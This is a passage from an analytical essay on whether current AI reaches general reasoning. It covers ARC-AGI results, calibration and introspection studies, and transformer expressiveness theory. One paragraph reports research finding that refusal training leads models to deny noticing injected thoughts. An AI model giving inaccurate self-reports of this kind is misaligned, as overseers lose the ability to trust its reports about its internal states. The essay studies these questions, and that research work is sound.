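Letter-string puzzles had been in print for decades, so GPT-3 might have learned them from its training text. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this in 2024 by shuffling the alphabet or replacing its letters with symbols, and giving the new order in the prompt. If the alphabet runs x, q, t, b, h and so on, then "x q t b" should change to "x q t h". The last letter is still replaced by the next one in the alphabet, but memories of the ordinary alphabet interfere. People still did well on simple versions, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

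Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles also tested counting, because the solver has to find positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were bad at counting for reasons unrelated to analogy. They showed that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems about as well as people if it could write and run code. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 understood the relation, but it doesn't show that the model could apply the relation immediately. People probably don't do that with a shuffled alphabet either, since most would look back at the list and move a finger along it.

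Lewis and Mitchell later found that the order of the options in story analogies affected GPT models' answers but not people's. Counting can't explain this problem. The models in this dispute are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

A 2025 study by Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, is more useful here because it looked at how a network can find such a relation in a single forward pass. The model, Llama 3 70B, saw triples of unrelated tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB, and had to complete a new one. The researchers traced three steps through its layers:

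1. Early layers replace each token with something like a variable, according to which tokens in the triple are the same.
2. Middle layers use the earlier triples to predict which variable comes next.
3. Later layers look up the token that this variable stands for in the new triple.

The shortcut that baboons seem to use wouldn't work on this task. ABA and ABB have the same entropy, because each contains two items of one kind and one of another, so the solver has to track which positions match. Treating an item according to its role rather than its identity is close to what Penn and colleagues regard as distinctively human. The pattern is very simple, but it shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to compare relations without writing anything down.

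### Three versions of ARC

Much harder tests come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not to perform well at familiar ones. His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are meant to require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can move. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the three versions that now exist.

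In ARC-AGI-1 the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rule might be to give the largest shape the colour of the smallest. To find it, the solver must see how the two grids in each pair are related and what those relations have in common, so even an easy puzzle is second-order. The solver must also learn which features matter, since position may matter in one puzzle but not in the next.

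ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Some rules have several steps that the solver must carry out in order, and others use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer. People averaged about 30 seconds per puzzle on the first version and about 300 on the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player that misunderstood a rule at the start will get stuck.

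Solving a level is not enough for full marks. If people typically need $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is roughly

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating people. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

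Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar standard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. The report gives individual scores near the maximum only for ARC-AGI-1, and those scores, 97% and 98%, come from only two people.

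### From 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months

In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. One forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treated the result as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. In ARC Prize's own tests the following month, o3 scored 6.5% on its high setting, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 8.6%. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* described these results as "common and complete failure" and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas.

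Scores then rose quickly. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, had scored 37.6%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November.

ARC-AGI-3 took even less time. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That is extremely low even with such harsh marking, since a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then stopped would have scored nearly 7%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

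| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Most of the newer figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which describes results that the foundation released on 4 December. In November, Mowshowitz had reported a slightly lower standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's list, which doesn't name the setup but gives the adapted scores for the other three models.

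In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. In the adapted setup, it also keeps the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes large gains from such changes. It seems fair to credit the models with the adapted scores, since a human player also remembers why she made her last move.

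Researchers studied three of the public games, then built a set of tools and instructions around Opus 4.6 that gave it hints about the games. With this help, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The people who wrote the instructions had evidently done some of the reasoning for the model.

### Whether the models worked out the rules

High scores could still overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar rules. The foundation suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained their models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the private ones were no longer really new. Its best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this colour code. The model must have seen ARC material before,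 but not necessarily anything close to the puzzles it was solving.

The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. Developers could still have trained models on many invented games in the same format, and the rise in scores from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months raises that suspicion. But because the private games have different rules, this training would help only if a model had learned something general about exploring games. Such learning is arguably second-order generalisation, though over a narrower range of tasks than Chollet had in mind.

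Blind search is a less likely explanation. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing and keeps a map of the states it has visited and the actions it hasn't tried. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of the test, far more than language models could at the time. On ARC-AGI-2, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles from searching for short programs without any neural network. So search can solve part of each test. But blind search takes many actions on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.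 It is hard to see how a system could do this without working out the rules.

Astra was less cost-efficient. If the run covered all 55 games in the set, its 99.9% score cost about $340 per game, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they completed. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. It notes that the games are small and have fixed goals, and that the same action always has the same effect, none of which is true of most work. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

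These results still seriously weaken the argument that AGI needs a new method. In 2025, a good test supported the claim that deep learning couldn't handle unfamiliar relations and rules, but results on that test now support the opposite claim. Deep learning may, however, be able to handle them only by reasoning explicitly.

### Thirty seconds is a long time

ARC doesn't settle that question, because nearly everything about it encourages explicit reasoning. Models can write as much as they like before they answer, and in ARC-AGI-3 only actions in the game count against them. Astra made heavy use of this, inventing a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next. One plan was to extend one coloured mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first.

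Other systems work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse. Its network doesn't change during a game, so everything it learns about the rules is in writing. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. If Lupyan is right that symbols outside the head make human reasoning about relations possible, these systems resemble people in relying on written symbols.

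With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup and 35.2% in the standard one. It evidently doesn't need a long chain of thought before every move, and some of its moves may well be intuitive. But the scores don't show which ones, because the model can still write notes before it chooses an action and read them on later turns. Each action also changes what the player sees, so the game itself provides intermediate steps.

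Results for base models, which answer without a chain of thought, come closer to testing intuition, and they favour the sceptics. In June 2025 Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 60.8% for o3. The foundation wrote in 2026 that the latest base models still did poorly on these puzzles. Even base models make more than one forward pass, since they write an answer one cell at a time and can use the cells already filled in. But Astra's looped design came later and chains facts internally much better than earlier models did, so it might also do better on the puzzles.

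People don't solve these puzzles at a glance either. In thirty seconds, someone can try an idea, find that it fails on the second example and try another, and in five minutes they can do this many times. They may see the rule suddenly at the end, but judging by the average times, they probably do a lot of checking first. A test of higher-order intuition would have to show the examples briefly and require an immediate answer, and most people would probably fail such a test on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

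## Knowing when a hunch is wrong

An ARC puzzle comes with examples to check an idea against. Most hunches come with no such check, so people have to rely on their own sense of how likely a hunch is to be right. That sense is a second-order judgement, and judging how far to trust it is a third-order one. These judgements matter for AGI because a system that could tell when its intuition had failed could manage with unreliable intuition. It could work slowly through the doubtful cases and answer the rest immediately.

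### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers 100 questions and is 80% confident in each answer, it should get about 80 right. If it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To measure this across all levels of confidence, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

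$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in group $b$.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user find its mistakes. If the model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 80 out of 100 right, its confidence doesn't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the rest. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence metacognitive sensitivity. A model that was 99% confident in its 80 right answers and 90% confident in its 20 wrong ones would be badly calibrated but perfectly sensitive, because a user could remove every mistake by discarding answers below 95% confidence. A common measure of sensitivity is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong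 one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

### What models know about their own knowledge

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on average, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) recounts. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence were usually too confident and were poor at judging which of their answers were correct.

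Moran and Whiting then tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular abilities. They asked 20 models, the newest of which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, then Claude, for example, should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it can't. The models showed hardly any such tendency, and it disappeared once Moran and Whiting allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Their confidence seemed to reflect something about what language models in general can do, but little about their own particular gaps.

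Moran and Whiting read the chains of thought and found that mathematics was only an apparent exception, because reasoning models were trying to solve each problem before saying whether they could. This is a sensible way to find out, but it is explicit reasoning. Judging a question by how hard it looks also isn't quite the same as judging one's own answer. *Metacognition* (2012), a review of research on people, similarly notes that someone can base confidence on information about the stimulus without representing their own decision.

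The models in this experiment mostly judged questions before attempting them, but doubt about a hunch comes after the hunch. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied confidence in an answer the model had already given. They showed Google's open model Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own short answer and had it rate its confidence without a chain of thought. Its calibration error was 12 percentage points, and it rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 71% of the time. That is well above chance, but relying on these ratings would still let many mistakes through.

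They also tested when the network computes its confidence. The line break after the answer comes before the request for a rating, so the network's internal state there can't depend on that request. They took this state from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted it into a run on which it had high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run were unchanged. Gemma had evidently assessed its answer internally before the request. The stored assessment also contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

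Training can improve this ability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. The training used only yes-or-no judgements, but the underlying confidence improved too.

### Finding mistakes without feedback

People often notice their own mistakes before anyone points them out. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews evidence that they do this by continuing to process a decision after making it. Suppose someone picks whichever of two options seems more likely to be right. That option must seem at least 50% likely to be right, so if their confidence is simply that probability, they can never think "I probably got that wrong". To detect an error, they need either more processing after the choice or a partly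 separate source of information. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares mathematical models of confidence and finds that only models with one of these features can account for error detection.

Gemma's confidence partly meets this condition, since it contains more than the probabilities that produced the answer. Yet language models have a poor record of using such information to correct themselves. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that models frequently failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they had to review them without outside help. Simple arithmetic shows why this is difficult. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes accuracy by

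$$(1-p)f - ps$$

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the better it has to be at telling which ones to change. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right at first, then revises them. If it spoils 10% of the right answers, it has to fix more than 40% of the wrong ones to improve its score.

More recent work suggests that the result depends on the task and the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that models may be able to check an answer against explicit constraints even if they can't improve their reasoning in general. For example, a model asked for a 14-line poem can count the lines. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-criticism as brittle and mostly useful in large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models failed to improve even with access to an oracle, a source that has the correct information,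 so detecting errors can't be their only problem. These findings don't rule out better self-correction in the newest large models, particularly those trained to check their steps in a long chain of thought, but that checking isn't intuitive.

### Whether reports about internal states are accurate

A model's statement that it feels unsure could come from its internal state or from imitating how people talk. A commenter on the forum post *What LLMs lack* gave the example of two-digit addition. Researchers have found that a language model combines three procedures to add such numbers, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes the method people use on paper. The commenter suggested that training on human text rewards this kind of imitation.

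Early experiments on models' self-knowledge gave conflicting results. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first was more accurate, which suggests it had information that couldn't be learned from its behaviour. But Song and colleagues found in 2025 that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

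Changing the internal state directly is a better test, because then the researchers know what an accurate report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. To get a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the network's state when the prompt mentioned bread and subtracted its average state for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the network while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

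In one of the odder failures, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had influenced its wording even though the model didn't report detecting it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to noticing a slip of the tongue. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the network's earlier states, Claude tended to say the word was intentional. Claude seems to have compared what it had said with a trace of what it was about to say, which is a useful way to catch errors, although an experimenter can fool it.

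Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results demonstrate introspection. In Lindsey's main experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that *something* was unusual, without representing its own state as such. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but no one intervened on its internal state. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

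This is a good objection to the claim that models observe their own thoughts, but it matters less for catching bad hunches. A person who feels that something is off often can't tell whether the problem lies in the question or in their own thinking, but the feeling is still a reason to check.

A later experiment tested whether models could locate a disturbance as well as detect it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and three open models had to identify the position in their first output token. The models' average accuracy was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% by chance. Random patterns of the same strength didn't produce this result, so the size of the disturbance can't explain it. Since the models answered in one forward pass, this is intuitive self-monitoring under the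 definition used here. However, the experiment used only the concepts on which each model had already done best, and the models often failed to recognize when nothing had been injected. One correctly answered "none" in only 63% of those runs. Singh and colleagues' philosophical point also still stands, because a system can locate a disturbance without having any idea of itself, as a burglar alarm does when it shows which window is open.

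### Whether assessment needs its own part

Harth thinks language models lack a specialised assessor, but allows in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that they may have some of the ability anyway. Harth treats whether they can manage without such a module as the decisive question.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the ability to detect injected concepts arises. Before its final stages of training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished version gave no false positives and detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. They also tested copies of another model from each stage of its training. The ability appeared with training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not with training on the better answers alone.

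The detection rate was low partly because training models to refuse some requests seems also to teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern associated with refusal, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. A model's statement that it notices nothing is therefore weak evidence that the information isn't there.

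Training had produced specialised components inside an ordinary network. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depended on largely different components. Zou and colleagues similarly found that a small group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and that one or two others helped select the position. Nobody had designed any of these components as an assessor. The brain may also lack a separate assessor, since Yeung and Summerfield concluded that people judge a decision partly with the systems that made it.

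So the claim that self-assessment needs a purpose-built part looks wrong, at least for simple cases. But Harth has in mind the slow reconsideration of a whole idea. That is much harder than rating a trivia answer or noticing an injected concept, and models are still unreliable at both of those.

People are unreliable too. Singh and colleagues cite research from 1977 in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour, and later work showing that people judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels. Familiarity is a shortcut much like the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found in language models. Even so, models are not better than people overall. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are generally overconfident. It reports that some have been more sensitive than people on particular tasks, such as predicting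 American football results, but mostly in small experiments. It also cites evidence that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, can describe how it makes decisions about as well as people can.

### Judging the judgement

Psychologists have measured third-order self-assessment in people. Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, showed 36 people two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85. On each trial, participants made three judgements:

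1. Which square has more dots?
2. Is your confidence in that answer high or low?
3. How certain are you that this confidence rating is appropriate?

The score for the second judgement compares two quantities. The first, $d'$, measures how well someone can tell the squares apart. The second, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce that person's confidence ratings. The ratio

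$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

is 1 if the ratings are as informative as the person's choices would allow, and 0 if they reveal nothing about which choices were right. On average it was 0.96 when people were certain of their confidence rating and 0.46 when they weren't. They could therefore tell when their confidence deserved to be trusted. Earlier experiments found that people can make such judgements up to at least fourth order.

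But the third layer may not require a new ability. In another part of the experiment, the same people gave a single confidence rating from 1 to 4. Zheng and colleagues assumed that people were certain of their rating when they chose 1 or 4, and uncertain of it when they chose 2 or 3. The resulting ratios, 0.98 and 0.45, were almost the same as before. At least for simple perception, being sure that one is sure seems to be the same as being very sure.

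A language model that gives its confidence as a percentage might already provide the same information, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent test. The closest work is by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They had small models attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer, then predict what share of those scores matched their "intrinsic confidence", which the researchers estimated from how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked again. If the prediction is $F_\text{pred}$ and the true share is $F_\text{true}$, the model's score is

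$$Z = 1 - (F_\text{pred} - F_\text{true})^2$$

Rewarding accurate predictions as well as accurate confidence scores helped models' stated confidence match their intrinsic confidence. On a 0-to-1 scale of this match, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, while GPT-5 scored 0.61 with special prompting. Liu and colleagues also report that the models' predictions about their own scores improved during training.

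These predictions are third-order in form, since they are judgements about confidence ratings, but they concern whether a rating matches the model's consistency, not whether it is a good guide to the truth. A model that always gives the same wrong answer, reports 99% confidence and predicts that this rating matches its intrinsic confidence would get a perfect score. The formula is also lenient, since a model that always predicted 0.5 would score at least 0.75 without any self-assessment. So the kind of third-order self-assessment that matters here, knowing when one's confidence is a poor guide to the truth, remains essentially unmeasured in language models.

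The viewers who missed the gorilla lacked this kind of self-knowledge, and a finer scale of confidence wouldn't have helped them. People usually learn when their certainty is unreliable by finding out they were wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites experiments in which models, unlike the human participants, had trouble adjusting their confidence based on how they had just performed.

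## Whether written reasoning can replace intuition

A model whose intuition is unreliable can still write out its reasoning, which helped a great deal on questions about chained facts and nested beliefs. But those questions can be answered by following known steps. According to premise 3 in the argument for a new method, explicit reasoning can't replace higher-order intuition in work without known steps, above all original research. Testing this premise requires finding out what a network gains by writing out its reasoning, and then whether doing so leads to new ideas or only to longer calculations.

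### What fits into one forward pass

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a list of swaps between pairs of cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, with each step depending on the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow the ball this way through an arbitrarily long list in one forward pass.

It could do better by working on many swaps at once. A few layers could combine each pair of neighboring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, and the next few could combine those rearrangements in pairs. A list of 64 swaps would shrink to 32 rearrangements, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes six rounds instead of 64 steps. $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a million swaps need only 20. But each round needs more layers, and a network has a fixed number of them, so for any given network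 some lists are too long.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise by proving that a transformer with no written steps and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are on. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought point to the same class. TC⁰ includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, but it excludes the puzzle with the cups unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.

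Lunt puts the limit more simply, arguing that GPT-3 can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps before the next token because it has 96 layers. Lunt's example is a famous number game that starts with 27 and repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Reaching 1 takes 111 steps, and nobody knows how to combine them the way swaps can be combined. The example is a good one, but 96 isn't a general limit. A model with 96 layers can handle more than 96 steps in problems like the cups, but in a chain of facts it can fail at the second step because it stored the fact it needs in the wrong layer.

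People have a similar limit when they answer fast. A commenter on Lunt's post pointed out that a conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds and a neuron needs about one millisecond to affect its neighbours, so a reaction can't depend on a chain of more than about 200 neurons. But a person can also think silently for an hour, with signals passing repeatedly through the same circuits, whereas an ordinary transformer has to produce a token at the end of each pass.

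### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that how much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with $n$, the length of the question.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Sorting a list |
| Proportional to $n$ | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the question once | Following the ball under the cups |
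| Up to a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way | Finding the output of a large network of logic gates |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Running any program until it stops |

The cups illustrate the second row. The model writes the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Computer scientists call the class in the third row P, for polynomial time, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that the match with P is exact. It also cites Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a shallow transformer solve serial problems that would otherwise need a proportionally deeper one.

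The proofs for the lower rows show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer does the following:

1. It writes a token that records the machine's current state, the symbol it has just put on the tape and the direction in which it moved.
2. It adds up all the recorded moves to find where the machine is now.
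3. It looks back for the last token from a visit to that place, which gives the symbol now on the tape there.
4. It looks up what the machine does in that state with that symbol, and writes the next token.

Each round takes only a fixed number of layers, and the written text serves as the machine's memory.

These results concern what a transformer can represent when researchers choose its weights and know in advance which program it has to run. They don't show that training would ever find such weights, a point that *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* also makes. Even without written steps, what models learn can fall far short of what they could represent. Multiplication is in TC⁰, yet language models have long been bad at multiplying large numbers in a single pass. The theorems also allow for very long written reasoning. For a question of 1,000 tokens, $n^2$ steps is a million tokens and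 $n^3$ is a billion.

How well training works is an empirical question, and the results have changed quickly. In mid-2024, some of the same essay's most persuasive evidence against general reasoning came from puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Even the largest models did badly, and their scores dropped almost to nothing when researchers disguised the puzzles with unrelated or meaningless words. Within months the essay was updated because o1-preview, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason at length in writing, did much better on both versions. OpenAI had changed how the model used its written steps, which was consistent with what the theorems allowed.

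### Is the model's memory wiped after each word?

Lunt thinks a language model is badly built for long thought, however much it writes. He thinks it works like a person on a deep problem who has to stop every ten seconds, write down one word, and then forget everything about the problem except the words written so far. Each time, the person would lose any sense of which ideas looked promising. Lunt calls the chain of thought a "hack" that only partly makes up for this loss.

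Transformers don't in fact forget in this way. For every token in the text, each layer computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The model stores information derived from these states, and when it processes a later token, each layer can consult what that layer stored for all the earlier ones. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the state for token $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, h_2^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

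where $F_l$ is whatever layer $l$ computes. In GPT-3, the stored information comes to about 2.4 million numbers per token (two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of the 96 layers). A hunch that never made it into words can therefore still affect what the model writes much later. The stored assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma is an example.

But the formula also shows what Lunt gets right. Each layer can consult only the output of the layer below it, for the current token and earlier ones. If a result first appears after layer 80, then layer 81 and those above it can use it in later passes, but layers 1 to 80 can't. The only way back to the bottom is through the written token, which becomes the input to the next pass. That is a narrow channel. GPT-3 chooses from 50,257 possible tokens, so each one can carry at most

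$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 16 \text{ bits}$$

whereas the state it replaces has 12,288 numbers in it.

A fairer version of Lunt's picture would give the thinker a recording of every ten-second stretch. Five seconds into a new stretch, she could replay the first five seconds of all the earlier ones. She couldn't begin a stretch with the conclusion of the last one unless she had put it into words. But she could use as many words as she liked, so a conclusion too rich for one word might still fit into a paragraph.

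Without written steps, the longest chain of dependent computations in a network with $L$ layers is $L$ layers long, however much filler the prompt contains. With $M$ written tokens, it can be up to

$$L \times (M + 1)$$

layers long. For GPT-3, a hundred written tokens raise the limit from 96 to 9,696.

Lunt also objects that a model cannot change a token once it has produced it. The model can still write that its approach has failed and try another, as DeepSeek's models did with Harth's card puzzle, and Lunt grants that this is better than nothing. The remaining objection is that reasoning in words is inefficient, because some thoughts may be hard to put into words and a model will lose something each time it has to do so. The architecture alone doesn't show how much this matters for research, since people also lose a good deal when they write up an idea and come back to it a week later.

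### Designs that reason without words

Lunt was criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replied that models can use a chain of thought to make intellectual progress that they can't make in a single forward pass, and that this is probably enough if they get enough training in using it. He added that if it isn't enough, companies could switch to recurrent designs, which feed a network's later states back into its earlier layers without turning them into words. *AI 2027* puts this switch in March 2027. One of the scenario's writers said the date came from asking friends at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who in 2023 and 2024 generally thought such designs were a few years away, and admitted that this was not a scientific survey.

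The two replies challenge different premises. If written reasoning is enough, premise 3 is false. If a recurrent network succeeds without writing anything, its reasoning is intuitive under the definition used here, so its success would count against premise 4, the claim that deep learning can't acquire the intuition reliably.

Researchers have built small recurrent models of the kind Lunt and Kokotajlo discuss. In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, described a method called Coconut, which uses the network's last internal state as the next input, in place of a word. With GPT-2, it scored 97% on a logic test that rewards exploring several paths, compared with 78% for the same model with a written chain of thought. On school maths problems it scored lower, 34% against 43%. The logic result fits Lunt's suspicion that words are a poor medium for exploring many possibilities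 at once, because an internal state can represent several partial paths together while a token commits the model to one. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and an artificial logic test is very different from research.

Training is the main obstacle. An ordinary transformer can learn from every word of a text at once, because the text already contains the next word at each point. A model that needs its own previous state as input has to work through the positions one after another, which wastes much of the hardware's capacity.

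Looped transformers avoid most of this problem because they still write a token after every pass and can be trained on many positions at once. This may be why looping seems to have reached a leading model first, if the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right. A looped model isn't what Lunt asked for, since its final state still reaches the bottom of the next pass only through a token. It escapes the TC⁰ limit only if the number of loops grows with the length of the problem. Twenty loops might be enough for a list of a million swaps, but any fixed number fails on some longer list. Astra also still relies on writing for long tasks, as its notes in the ARC-AGI-3 games showed.

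As of late 2026, wordless reasoning supplements written reasoning in the strongest models but has not replaced it. Of Kokotajlo's replies, only the first can be tested against the evidence so far.

### New ideas or long calculations

Written steps can replace intuition in a long calculation, but Lunt claims they can't produce the connection that solves a hard problem. In 2025, Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't generate important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. Three mathematical results from 2026 are the best test so far, because the models behind them could reason at length in writing and mathematicians had tried to solve all three problems for decades.

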